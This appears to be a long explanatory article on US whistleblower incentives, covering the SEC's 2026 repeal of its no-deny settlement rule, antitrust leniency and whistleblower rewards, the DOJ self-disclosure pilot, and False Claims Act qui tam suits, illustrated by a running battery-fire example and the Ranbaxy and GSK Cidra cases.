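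In 2018 the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that litigates against federal agencies, petitioned the SEC to let defendants settle while denying the allegations. The SEC refused in January 2024. Gary Gensler, then its chair, argued that defendants would dismiss their penalties as a cost of doing business, and that the SEC would have given up its chance to prove them wrong in court. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that the public should judge criticism of the government for itself and that the ban on denials kept people from hearing it.

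Opponents had also challenged the rule in court. The Second Circuit upheld it in 2021, reasoning that a defendant who insists on denying the allegations can refuse to settle. Edith Jones, a judge on the Fifth Circuit, thought people who can't afford years of litigation have no real choice. In a 2022 opinion quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Rescinds No-Deny Policy, Allowing Settling Parties to Dispute Allegations* (2026), she described their alternatives as permanent silence or bankruptcy.

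The Ninth Circuit gave the fullest ruling in August 2025, in *Powell v. USSEC* (Bress, 2025). The court asked whether defendants may give up their free-speech right to deny the SEC's allegations as part of a settlement. It applied a test that weighs the government's interest in such a promise against the public harm of enforcing it. The promise passed for three reasons. Defendants in SEC cases often have lawyers and understand what they are signing. The promise is closely tied to the dispute, since the SEC gives up its chance to prove the allegations and the defendant gives up the right to deny them. The penalty for breaking the promise is also mild, because the SEC can only ask a judge to reopen the case.

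The ruling was narrow. The judges rejected the idea that the SEC could silence people to protect public confidence in its work, and warned that the agency could not use the rule to stop defendants from criticising it. They noted that some settlements seemed broader than the rule, and left defendants free to challenge those settlements individually.

The SEC had won, but on May 18, 2026 it abolished the rule anyway. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) concludes that the harm from public denials "may be minimal" and that the rule may have made the agency look as if it were avoiding criticism. The release also gives four practical reasons:

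- The SEC knew of no case that it had tried to reopen because of a denial, and old cases are hard to prove once memories fade.
- Social media has blurred the line between public and private statements.
- Most federal agencies, including the Justice Department, have no such rule.
- Without it, the SEC can settle with people who would never sign such a promise, and may return money to investors sooner.

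The first reason is inconclusive, because a remedy that the SEC never used may have been useless or may have kept people quiet by threat alone. Neily (2026), in *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak*, reports that many people who settled are now eager to tell their stories, which suggests that the promise did restrain them. Neily wrote for the Cato Institute, which supported the challengers in *Powell*. The comparison with other agencies is better evidence, although the release gives no figures on what happens when their defendants deny the allegations.

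The SEC also promised not to enforce the old clauses. They remain in the contracts, as Mondaq's *SEC Rescinds Long-Standing “No-Deny” Policy For Settlements* notes, but the SEC will not ask a court to reopen a case over them. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the *Powell* challengers' appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'*.

The SEC can still demand an admission or settle without one. According to Mondaq's *SEC Rescinds “No-Deny” Settlement Policy*, future commissioners may demand admissions more often, now that defendants who admit nothing are free to deny everything. The article also predicts that SEC staff will negotiate less over the wording of the allegations. That would hurt the engineer, because investors' lawyers often base their own complaints on SEC orders.

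The change also affects whistleblowers who did nothing wrong. The battery company could now pay a penalty and announce the same day that it never hid any fires, contradicting the employee who reported them. If the announcement misled investors, it could itself violate securities law, but someone would have to prove that.

### Testifying after admitting nothing

Even the old no-deny clauses left defendants free to give any testimony the law required and to contest the facts in cases that did not involve the SEC. A defendant who had promised not to deny the allegations in public could still truthfully deny them on the witness stand.

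Suppose the engineer knew about the fires when she signed the false certificate. She settles with the SEC over the certificate, admits nothing and agrees to testify. The company refuses to settle, and the SEC takes it to trial, where the SEC's lawyer asks her whether she knew about the fires when she signed.

If a defendant who settled did what the SEC alleged and denies it under oath, she commits perjury, a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Her settlement is no defence, because it records only that she took no position on the allegations. A truthful admission doesn't contradict the settlement either, but it goes into the trial record, where investors and prosecutors can use it. The non-admission clause may therefore do little more than postpone the admission for a defendant who testifies, and is worth much more to one who never has to give evidence.

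A cooperating insider could invoke the Fifth Amendment, but refusing to answer would break her cooperation agreement. If investors later sued her and she refused again, the jury could hold her silence against her. An immunity order would remove the criminal risk of answering truthfully, but not the risk of investor lawsuits. Her lawyer should resolve her position with the criminal prosecutors before she testifies.

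An insider can't avoid the problem by talking to the SEC informally. Before the SEC opens a formal investigation, its staff can't require an oath, though a witness may agree to take one. Lying to them is a crime with or without an oath, because a separate federal law covers false statements to government officials.

The company's lawyer then cross-examines the insider. He can ask what penalty she avoided and whether SEC staff have recommended credit for her help yet. If they haven't, he can suggest that she is shaping her testimony to please them. If she has also applied for an award, he can point out that she could receive up to 30 percent of what his client pays.

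He can also use the non-admission clause itself by asking why she wouldn't admit to the SEC what she now tells the jury. She can honestly answer that she wanted to protect herself from lawsuits, but that makes her sound calculating. A witness who has pleaded guilty doesn't have this problem.

The end of the no-deny rule makes matters worse for a careless witness, because she is now free to deny the allegations in public. If the engineer settles in June and posts online that she did nothing wrong, the company's lawyer can read the post to the jury when she testifies to the opposite. If she instead changes her story to match the post, the SEC can confront her with what she told its staff in the proffer. If she expects to testify, she should say nothing publicly about the allegations.

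### What a subpoena overrides

A witness may also have promised an employer to keep quiet. The best-known American example is Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, who had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company sued him in Kentucky, where he lived, and a judge there ordered him not to disclose its secrets. A Mississippi court still allowed him to give sworn pretrial testimony in that state's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. He testified in November 1995, knowing that a Kentucky judge might punish him when he went home. Brown & Williamson dropped its suit in 1997 as part of a wider settlement between the industry and the states.

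A private contract generally can't excuse someone from a valid subpoena, an order to testify or produce documents. If it could, any company could block its employees' evidence by having them sign such a contract. The company can still object that an answer would reveal confidential legal advice, as Brown & Williamson's lawyers did repeatedly, or ask the judge to keep trade secrets out of the public record. A subpoena also doesn't cancel an order from another state's court, which is why Wigand's position was so dangerous.

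The protection also covers only the testimony. CBS held back a recorded television interview with Wigand for months, partly because it feared that Brown & Williamson would sue it for inducing him to break his contract. He could describe the company's research to a lawyer in Mississippi, but he risked a breach of contract claim if he repeated the same facts to a reporter.

A subpoena solves the battery engineer's contract problem only once an investigator knows to send her one. If the company has hidden the fires well, nobody outside will know that she ran the tests, so she still depends on Rule 21F-17 for the first contact.

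### Safety reports that concede nothing

Some safety regulators use non-admission terms much earlier, when a company first reports a problem. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Under 21 CFR 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that it did. Under a similar rule from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers most household goods, a company that reports a possible hazard need not admit that its product is defective and may deny it (16 CFR 1115.12).

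Both rules address a conflict between regulators, who want to hear about a fire before anyone knows what caused it, and companies that fear lawsuits and would rather finish investigating first. Under the consumer rule, companies are not supposed to wait for certainty, and separating the report from the question of fault makes reporting early less risky for them. In an SEC settlement, by contrast, the non-admission clause comes at the end, when the agency already has most of its evidence.

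A report that is "not necessarily" an admission may still turn out to be one, and the rules don't stop others from investigating the facts in it. If the battery company reports nine fires, an injured customer's lawyer can look into all nine.

These terms protect the company and don't shield the engineer from retaliation, but she can cite them to her manager. If the packs go into electric bicycles and the manager says that reporting the fires would be admitting a defect, she can show him the rule. That may persuade a manager who fears lawsuits, though not one who is hiding the fires to keep the product on sale.

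There is no direct evidence that non-admission terms make anyone more willing to report. The closest studies examine how the SEC treats companies that cooperate. *SEC enforcement* (Files, 2012) found that, among companies that had corrected their published accounts, those that cooperated were more likely to face sanctions, perhaps because their help strengthened the SEC's cases. *On the SEC's Enforcement Cooperation Program* (Leone, Li and Liu, 2021) found that the SEC began to reward cooperation after it introduced its formal programme in 2010, and found some evidence that companies responded by cooperating more in good faith.

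That result suggests that explicit promises of leniency can change companies' behaviour, but the 2010 programme brought several changes at once, and non-admission settlements existed long before it. The safety rules' effect is no easier to test, because they apply to every company that must report, which leaves no comparison group. The end of the no-deny rule may eventually show whether defendants settle more readily when they can deny the allegations, but it won't show whether an engineer reports a fire sooner because the report is not an admission. The SEC wrote that it could not easily estimate how much the freedom to deny allegations matters to defendants.

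## Leniency for participants: cartels and corporate fraud

The SEC rarely spares a cooperating individual altogether, and it decides each case separately. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division makes a firmer promise to members of cartels, which are groups of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. The first member to confess escapes prosecution if it meets published conditions. Customers seldom notice a cartel, because they see only a high price, so most of the people who know about it are participants.

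### What the first to confess receives

According to the Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy For Individuals*, the Antitrust Division announced its present approach to companies on August 10, 1993. The individual policy later added terms for people who come forward alone. The department's *7-3.000*, the antitrust chapter of its manual for prosecutors, gives the current conditions. To qualify for "Type A" leniency, a company must report before the Division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. It must also come forward promptly once it discovers the conduct, confess as a company, cooperate throughout, and try to compensate the victims. A company that coerced others into the cartel, or clearly led or started it, does not qualify.

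Type A leniency also covers the company's current directors, officers and employees, as long as they cooperate. The promise does not mention former employees, so a sales manager who joined in the price-fixing and then lost his job may have to make his own deal.

A company that applies later can still get "Type B" leniency if it is the first to qualify and the Division doesn't yet have evidence likely to convict it. The Division may also protect the company's employees, but it doesn't have to. Type B leniency isn't available to individuals who apply alone. They must apply before the Division has opened an investigation or heard of the cartel from another source. Anyone who is too late has to negotiate immunity or a non-prosecution agreement case by case.

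Because timing matters, a company's lawyer can reserve the company's place with a "marker" before it has finished investigating. The lawyer has to name the client and the industry and describe some evidence of a crime. While one applicant holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same cartel. The Division then issues a conditional letter, followed by a final one, normally after all the trials are over.

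Unlike most defendants who settle with the SEC, a leniency applicant has to confess, and its customers' lawyers will want to use that confession.

### Why second place is worth so little

Suppose two battery makers, A and B, have fixed their prices. Each expects to earn another $20 million if the cartel continues. If neither confesses, there is a 10 percent chance that both will be convicted and fined $100 million each. These figures are invented, although $100 million is the standard maximum fine for a company.

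| | B waits | B reports today |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gains $10m, B gains $10m | A loses $100m, B gets $0 |
| **A reports today** | A gets $0, B loses $100m | Each loses $50m on average |

If both wait, each earns $20 million minus an expected fine of $10 million. If only A reports, it gives up its future profits but pays no fine, while B pays the full fine. If both report on the same day, each has an even chance of being first.

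The two firms do best if both wait, so leniency doesn't break up a cartel whose members trust each other completely. But with these figures, A does better to report once it thinks the chance that B will report today is above one in six.

If the Division excused every member that confessed, A could safely collect its profits until B reported, then confess as well and pay nothing. Under the "first only" rule, waiting is risky for A, because by the time it learns that B has reported, it can no longer be excused.

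Suspicion from outside has a similar effect. If A thinks the chance of detection has risen from 10 to 30 percent, waiting costs it $10 million on average even if B never reports, so A should report regardless of what it expects B to do. But A has to report before the Division has enough evidence to convict it.

The table leaves out private lawsuits. Customers of a cartel can normally sue for three times what they overpaid, but a successful leniency applicant can avoid the tripling. Suppose customers have already overpaid each firm by $30 million, and any firm the Division convicts also pays $90 million in damages. If the confessing firm also had to pay $90 million, A should report only if it thinks B is more than about 65 percent likely to report. If the confessing firm pays $30 million, the threshold falls to about 28 percent. That is still well above one in six, which helps explain why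 a company might discover a cartel and not report it.

### An employee can overtake the company

The companies' employees can also try to report first. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects them from retaliation whether they report to a supervisor or to the government, as National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026) explains. The act also protects employees who took part in the violation, unless they planned and initiated it. Its procedure and remedies resemble those of Sarbanes-Oxley.

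In July 2025, the Division also began offering whistleblowers a share of criminal fines. It pays them under a law that lets the Postal Service reward informants, so the crime must affect the mail in some way. This requirement is easy to meet. In the case that led to the first award, the only link was that the conspirators had sent some documents by mail.

*The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (King & Spalding, 2026) explains how the programme interacts with leniency. Ryan Tansey, who wrote it, helped launch the programme as a section chief in the Division and now advises companies. To qualify for a reward, a tip must contribute to a criminal fine of at least $1 million, and the reward is normally 15 to 30 percent of the fine. Participants can collect unless they coerced others or clearly led or started the cartel. The information must be new to the Division, but the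 Division may already know about the cartel, so several people can earn rewards from one investigation and share up to 30 percent of the fine.

For a sales manager who joined the price-fixing calls at firm A, a great deal depends on who gets there first.

| Who reports first | The manager's risk of prosecution | The manager's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | None if he qualifies for individual leniency | Possibly 15 to 30 percent of the fines |
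| Firm A | None under Type A leniency, if he still works there and cooperates | Probably none, because he is already obliged to help |
| Firm B | Real, unless he negotiates immunity or an NPA | Possible if he has new information and no subpoena has reached him |

If both firms pay $100 million fines, the manager could receive $30 million to $60 million. Only one organisation or person can get leniency for each conspiracy, so if he applies first, his employer may lose its chance at leniency. His employer then has to pay a fine, and he may collect part of it.

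A participant who wants both leniency and a whistleblower reward would have to apply for each. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Antitrust Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* that someone who only reports through the whistleblower hotline gets none of the protections of leniency. A participant who fills in the online form hoping for a reward, without first asking a lawyer about leniency, could give prosecutors a confession.

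The first reward came in January 2026. A whistleblower received $1 million for exposing bid-rigging at EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars, which agreed to a $3.28 million fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. Mondaq's *Special Delivery* (2026) notes that the reward was about the maximum share of the fine allowed. It also reports that Omeed Assefi, a senior official in the Division, claimed there had been a "frenzy" of people coming forward and that criminal antitrust cases without a whistleblower were "becoming a rarity". Assefi was promoting a programme his own office runs, and one award is little evidence for either claim.

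### Evidence that leniency breaks up cartels

Nobody can count the cartels that were never caught, so researchers must infer the effect of leniency from the ones that were. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) predicted that if the 1993 policy worked, discoveries would jump at first as members of existing cartels rushed to confess, then fall below their old level because fewer companies would risk forming new cartels. He examined twenty years of American cartel prosecutions and found this pattern.

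The later fall is hard to explain if leniency only helped the Division catch cartels that would have formed anyway. But the study covers only one reform in one country, and any other change in cartel enforcement in the 1990s could have contributed to the fall.

Laboratory experiments let researchers change one rule at a time. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had pairs of participants set prices against each other and let them form illegal cartels. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining ones charged higher prices. Participants were willing to pay a fine themselves to report a partner who undercut them, and this threat discouraged undercutting. Leniency deterred more cartels, though those that still formed were more stable. When the researchers paid people to report, prices fell to the competitive level.

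The experiment's results support the Division's decision to add rewards in 2025. They also suggest that leniency alone may leave the most disciplined cartels in place, which is consistent with the payoff table. Because participants risked only small sums and could not go to prison, the experiment is better evidence of which rules work best than of how large their effects would be.

Leniency applications fell in many countries in the second half of the 2010s. Lawyers often blame the cost of applying to many authorities at once and the risk of private lawsuits, since a company that confesses may owe damages to customers in several countries. The American requirement to report "promptly" may also deter a company that has already spent months deciding. Another possible explanation is that leniency has worked and there are fewer cartels left to confess. The number of applications can't show which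 explanation is right, just as the number of tips can't show whether the SEC's programme is working.

Tansey of King & Spalding, who sees leniency decisions from the company's side, accepts that private lawsuits can make applying for leniency too costly. But he argues that whistleblower rewards give companies more reason to apply, because a company that stays silent now runs a greater risk that an employee will talk.

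### The 2024 offer to individuals

In April 2024 the Justice Department's Criminal Division tried something similar outside antitrust. Nicole Argentieri, who then led it, sets out the terms in Argentieri, in *Criminal Division’s Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals*. Under this pilot, a participant in certain kinds of corporate crime receives an NPA if they meet all of its conditions:

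- They tell the Department about misconduct it did not know of, before any government inquiry and before anyone threatens to expose it.
- They disclose everything they know, including the full extent of their own role.
- They give substantial help against people who are at least as culpable.
- They give up their profits and compensate victims.

The pilot covers financial-market schemes involving public companies, along with foreign bribery, health care fraud and several other areas. It excludes chief executives, chief financial officers, government officials, anyone who organised or led the scheme, and people with certain criminal records. The battery engineer who signed a false certificate might qualify if the company used it to deceive investors, but the executive who ordered her to sign would not qualify if he led the scheme.

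The requirement that the information be new to the Department creates a serious risk, because the engineer can't tell whether a colleague has already called. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Criminal Division Initiates Self-Disclosure Pilot Program for Individuals* (2024) points out that someone can report themselves and then fail to qualify. Prosecutors may still offer an NPA at their discretion. An antitrust applicant can find out whether leniency is available when asking for a marker, but Argentieri describes no such step in the pilot.

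In the first section's invented example, the engineer faced a 10 percent chance of punishment if she got no promise. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Department already knows about the fires, and is certain she would get an NPA if it doesn't. If prosecutors charge a quarter of the people who arrive too late, reporting reduces her risk to 5 percent. If they charge half, her risk is still 10 percent, so the pilot hasn't helped her. Prosecutors could reduce this uncertainty by letting a lawyer ask, without naming the client, whether they already know about a particular scheme.

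The Department does not appear to have published how many people have obtained an agreement under the pilot. A low number would be hard to interpret, since informants who obtain one may not want to announce it.

The Criminal Division offers awards and leniency through separate pilots. The award pilot, launched in 2024, pays for tips about corporate crime but excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, a rule the Department of Justice describes as stricter than the SEC's. Participants can seek a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) instead. National Law Review's *DOJ Pays First $1 Million Award Under New Antitrust Whistleblower Program* (2026) reports that the award pilot had paid nobody by early March 2026 and notes that prosecutions and forfeitures take a long time.

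### October 2026: participants in, then out

On October 1, 2026, the Justice Department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division issued Directive 26-12 on corporate crime. Under the directive, the division's leaders are to design incentives for whistleblowers, including those "who participated in the criminal conduct" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). Prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company are to give "great weight" to several factors, including threats to safety and whether managers knew of or concealed the misconduct.

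Nineteen days later the division launched the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program. *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026) describes payments of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges. Whistleblowers don't have to wait for a conviction or for the government to collect money, and they can still claim a larger award later. But the eligibility rules in the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) require that the person "did not actively participate in the fraud".

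This doesn't necessarily contradict the directive, which called for several programmes. The division could pay bystanders through this one and offer participants non-prosecution agreements through another, as the Criminal Division does. Until then, the new programme gives participants in these frauds no reason to come forward, though it may make them worry that colleagues will report them for a reward.

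The programme covers health care fraud and fraud on programmes run by certain federal departments, so it would not normally help the battery engineer. Even if it did, she would need another $130,000 to make reporting worthwhile, and a guaranteed $30,000 would not be enough. The payment could matter much more to a care worker at a fraudulent hospice, who earns less and has fewer shares to lose. The division says it particularly wants tips about hospices and home health care.

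### Freeing the guilty and trusting their word

Leniency lets some guilty people go unpunished. In the battery cartel, firms A and B did the same thing, and A escaped punishment only because its lawyer called the Division sooner. Someone who thinks punishment should match guilt will find that unfair even if leniency produces good results.

The usual defense of leniency is that without it both firms would probably escape punishment. In the example, the two firms face expected fines totaling $20 million if both stay silent, but if one confesses, the other is fined $100 million. Total punishment rises fivefold even though one guilty firm pays no fine, and that firm must still compensate its victims. This defense is weaker if the Division would soon have caught the cartel anyway, which is why the conditions for leniency become stricter once the Division has evidence.

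Leniency might also make companies more willing to join a cartel, because they could expect to escape punishment by reporting it later. The "first only" rule makes that plan risky, since another member could also be planning to report first.

Excluding ringleaders makes leniency look fairer, but ringleaders often know the most. The antitrust policy limits this loss of information by excluding only a company that "clearly" led or originated the cartel, so two equal partners can both remain eligible. The 2024 pilot excludes every chief executive and chief financial officer, even one who joined the scheme late and did little.

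The other half of the objection is that a witness who escapes prison by accusing others has a reason to exaggerate. The final leniency letter normally comes after the trials, so a defence lawyer can attack the witness's motives, as with an SEC cooperator still waiting for credit. In response, prosecutors can check the story against other evidence. Tansey writes that cartel cases rarely succeed because of a single witness, and prosecutors usually need several people to explain the messages and corroborate one another. In a cartel, the other company's records and employees can provide that corroboration.

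*Cash At Indictment* (2026), by the defence firm Benesch, makes a sharper version of the complaint. It argues that the new fraud programme pays for accusations rather than truth, because a grand jury that approves charges hears only the government's side. Benesch is right that charges prove little, but the whistleblower doesn't decide whether to file them. A flat payment at that stage also has an advantage over a share of the final penalty, because the witness already has the money by the time of the trial and keeps it even if the jury acquits. The possibility of a larger award later removes this advantage in the biggest cases, where millions of dollars for the whistleblower may depend on the outcome.

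None of this shows how often leniency produces false testimony. The risk seems lower when an informant brings documents that prosecutors can check than when the case depends on someone's memory of a conversation.

### One company and no rival

Leniency can expose harmful product decisions when competitors make them together. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the agreement. But the battery company hid its fires alone, so no other firm took part that could confess in exchange for leniency.

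The race to report then has to be between the company and its own staff. The Justice Department's corporate policy encourages companies to report by committing the department not to prosecute those that disclose voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem promptly, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. Argentieri argues that the pilot program for individuals adds pressure, because an employee may report first if the company delays.

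Colleagues are less likely than competitors to report each other. Rival firms make separate decisions and may be glad to see each other punished. Employees of one firm share an employer that can promote them, dismiss them, pay for their lawyers and arrange for them to tell the same story. They may also be friends. A race to report starts only if each employee believes that someone else might report.

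The chance of a report therefore depends heavily on how many people know. If six employees know about the fires and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting this year, the chance that at least one does is about 17 percent. With sixty employees, it is about 84 percent. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which is optimistic because one manager's threat may frighten them all. A company can also reduce the risk of a report by telling fewer people, though this hinders its engineering somewhat.

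Bystanders have no reason to seek leniency, but the risk that they will report can push participants to seek it first. If colleagues who only watched the tests can earn an award, the engineer who signed the certificate has to worry that they will report her, and a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) gives her a way to protect herself by reporting first. Paying bystanders while offering participants an NPA could therefore lead both to report, even if participants never receive any money. The cartel studies don't test this combination, because their subjects were firms or players acting as firms, and the 2024 pilot has produced no public results that could be used to test it.

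Such a race to report may not motivate the people at the top. A chief executive who ordered the concealment gains nothing from the pilot program, and he may also control whether the company discloses. Disclosure would protect the shareholders but give prosecutors the evidence to charge him. He therefore has a strong reason to keep the company quiet, so disclosure depends on the board overruling him or someone below him reporting the concealment.

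Leniency also helps only people who fear prosecution. If the company broke no criminal law by hiding the fires, a promise not to prosecute the engineer does not help her.

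## Drug makers: employees who sue on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, lets a whistleblower sue in the government's name and keep a share of whatever the suit recovers. This is called a qui tam suit, and the person who brings it is called a relator. By contrast, a whistleblower who goes to the SEC or the Antitrust Division provides information and waits for officials to decide whether to act. Drug makers are frequent targets of qui tam suits because public programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid pay for so many prescriptions.

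The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers cheated the Union Army. In *The False Claims Act Works*, Grassley (2026) recalls an officer who paid $119 each for 1,000 mules, some blind and diseased. Congress weakened the law during the Second World War. By 1981 the Justice Department was taking civil action in only 28 of 393 fraud cases that other agencies had sent it. Grassley, a senator from Iowa, wrote the 1986 amendments that revived the law.

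### How a suit proceeds

The relator's lawyer files the complaint in federal court under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and the company. The lawyer also gives the Justice Department a written disclosure of substantially all the important evidence the relator has. Under the U.S. Code, the Department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join, but a judge can extend the deadline, and in drug cases the extensions have lasted years. During that time, the relator may still be working for the managers she has sued.

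If the Department joins, it takes over the case, and the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds, depending on how much she contributed. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent of any proceeds. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, a penalty for each false claim, and the relator's legal costs.

Suppose the Army buys $5 million of packs from the battery engineer's employer under a contract that requires them to pass a fire test, and the company sends false results. If the packs are worthless, the company owes $15 million before penalties. The engineer would receive between $2.25 million and $3.75 million if the Department joined, and between $3.75 million and $4.5 million if she won alone. Winning alone is much harder, because the Department tends to join the stronger cases and, when it joins, handles most of the case itself.

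A relator whose case rests mainly on information that was already public gets at most 10 percent of the recovery. If she pursues the case without the government and the court finds her claim clearly frivolous, it can order her to pay the company's legal fees.

### Rivals, participants and retaliation

Once someone has sued, nobody except the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts. This first-to-file rule creates a race much like the one for antitrust leniency, but complaints are secret and employees can't reserve a place with a marker. An employee may therefore spend months gathering documents for a case that a colleague has already filed. The Act also has no equivalent of the SEC's 120-day grace period for employees who report to their company first.

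A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and the law sets no minimum for the reduced share. A relator convicted of a crime for their part in the fraud gets nothing. A chemist who typed false test results on a manager's orders but is not prosecuted can still collect the usual percentage.

But filing gives the chemist no immunity, and the written disclosure describes the chemist's own conduct to the department that employs the prosecutors. If the chemist's lawyer negotiates protection before filing, a colleague may file first. Under *Commercial Litigation*, a chapter of the Justice Department's manual, individuals who disclose early and cooperate can have their civil damages reduced, though never below the government's full loss.

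A relator who suffers retaliation can win reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay, interest and legal costs, and has three years to sue. Contractors can claim too. The protection extends to "other efforts to stop" violations, so an employee who complained only to a manager may qualify, unlike Paul Somers under Dodd-Frank. But those efforts have to concern false claims, so an employee who told her boss only that the tablets were dangerous may struggle to show that she was trying to stop a fraud on the government.

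The False Claims Act has no equivalent of the SEC's rule against agreements that keep employees from reporting violations, so courts decide whether to enforce a signed release. In *Green v. Northrop* (1995), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a release that an employee had signed before the government knew of the alleged fraud. In *Hall v. Teledyne Wah Chang* (1997), it enforced one because the government already knew. An employee who signs a release in exchange for severance pay therefore can't be certain that she can still sue, because that may depend on what investigators knew when she signed.

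### When a bad drug becomes a false claim

The Act protects public money, so a relator has to connect the safety failure to a payment. The FDA approves a drug with a particular formula, strength and purity. If the manufacturer knowingly sells batches that don't meet those specifications, and a pharmacist bills Medicaid for the tablets in good faith, the manufacturer has still caused a false claim, because Medicaid paid for the approved drug and the patient received something else.

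The falsehood must also be material. The Act (*31 U.S.C. §§ 3729-3733*) defines a material falsehood as one with "a natural tendency to influence" payment. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. A company that tells regulators about a defect may therefore weaken any later suit, which gives it a reason to report early in addition to the non-admission terms attached to some FDA reports. A relator has a harder case when the FDA knows about a fault but leaves the drug on sale to avoid a shortage, because the relator then has to explain why the fault mattered.

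Proof that a drug maker broke a manufacturing rule may not be enough for a relator to win. In *Rostholder v. Omnicare* (2014), the relator alleged that a company had repackaged drugs in a building where it also handled penicillin, contrary to FDA safety rules. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case because Medicare and Medicaid pay for approved drugs, and their statutes do not make payment depend on compliance with those rules. A relator in that court needs evidence that something was wrong with the drugs or that the company lied about them.

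| Failure | Can it support a suit? |
|---|---|
| The company knowingly sells weak tablets to Medicaid patients | Yes |
| The company sells the same tablets only to private buyers | No, because no federal money is involved |
| A drug has a dangerous side effect that the company neither knew of nor recklessly ignored | No, because the company did not act knowingly |
| The company disclosed the fault and the government kept paying | Probably not |
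| The factory breaks hygiene rules, but nobody can show a fault in the tablets | Not on that ground alone in the Fourth Circuit |

Advice from regulators is an even weaker basis for a suit. Under a policy that the Justice Department restored in September 2026, ignoring non-binding guidance can't by itself establish liability, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Formalizes Key FCA Enforcement Reforms*, although it can help show what the company knew. The battery engineer can't sue on the government's behalf if her employer sells only to private car makers, even if its battery packs catch fire.

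### Ranbaxy and its invented test data

*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) begins on August 18, 2004, at the Indian offices of Ranbaxy Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs. Rajinder Kumar gave Dinesh Thakur, who worked for him managing the company's research information, a World Health Organization report on Vimta Labs, a contractor that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS medicine. *Capping a scandal* (The Week, 2019) reports that the inspection of Vimta, done for the South African government, had uncovered fraud in those tests.

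Kumar asked Thakur to find out how far the problem went. Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with its own records, and found invented or missing data for many products. Kumar took the findings to the company's directors. Thakur says the company knew of the problems before he reported them to outsiders and did not correct them (Tucker, 2013, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*). Both men left the company.

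In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. He then spent years helping its investigators, and in 2007 he filed a qui tam suit in Maryland. According to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*, the complaint alleged that Ranbaxy regularly falsified data and sold drugs that differed from their specifications or from the FDA-approved formula. The government later joined the suit.

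The case ended on May 13, 2013. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including lying to the government, according to Eban (2013), in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) divides the $500 million into $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for the civil claims. Gaffney (2013), in *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*, puts the federal share of the civil settlement at $231 million and Thakur's award at $48.6 million, about 21 percent of that share.

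The settlement came nearly eight years after Thakur's first letter. The Ohio Attorney General lists 26 affected products, which Ranbaxy made at various times between April 2003 and September 2010, so some of the suspect manufacturing took place five years after Thakur had told the FDA. In 2008, the agency blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs after its own inspections, which Thakur's letters had prompted. That order did more for patients than the settlement. The lawsuit mainly punished the company and paid Thakur, and its complaint stayed sealed until the day of the guilty plea.

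Thakur wrote to the FDA two years before he sued, so the prospect of an award probably didn't prompt the first letter. The possible award may have done more to help him persist, or to make his lawyers willing to work for years without a fee.

### The Cidra plant

Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), found serious failures when she visited the company's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. She says that she warned GSK and that it fired her instead of fixing the failures (Fierce Pharma, *GSK to pay $750M over adulterated drugs*). She sued in 2004 (JURIST, *GlaxoSmithKline settles false-claim lawsuit for $750 million*, 2010).

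The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* describes tablets of the antidepressant Paxil CR that split in two, so some patients may have swallowed a half with no active drug. The plant that made them also mixed different drugs in the same bottle and failed to keep microbes out of an ointment for skin infections and a sterile anti-nausea drug.

| | Ranbaxy | Cidra |
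|---|---|---|
| Relator | Dinesh Thakur | Cheryl Eckard |
| Suit filed | 2007 | 2004 |
| Settlement | 2013 | 2010 |
| Total paid, criminal and civil | $500 million | $750 million |
| Federal part of the civil money | $231 million | $436 million |
| Relator's award | $48.6 million (21%) | About $96 million (22%) |

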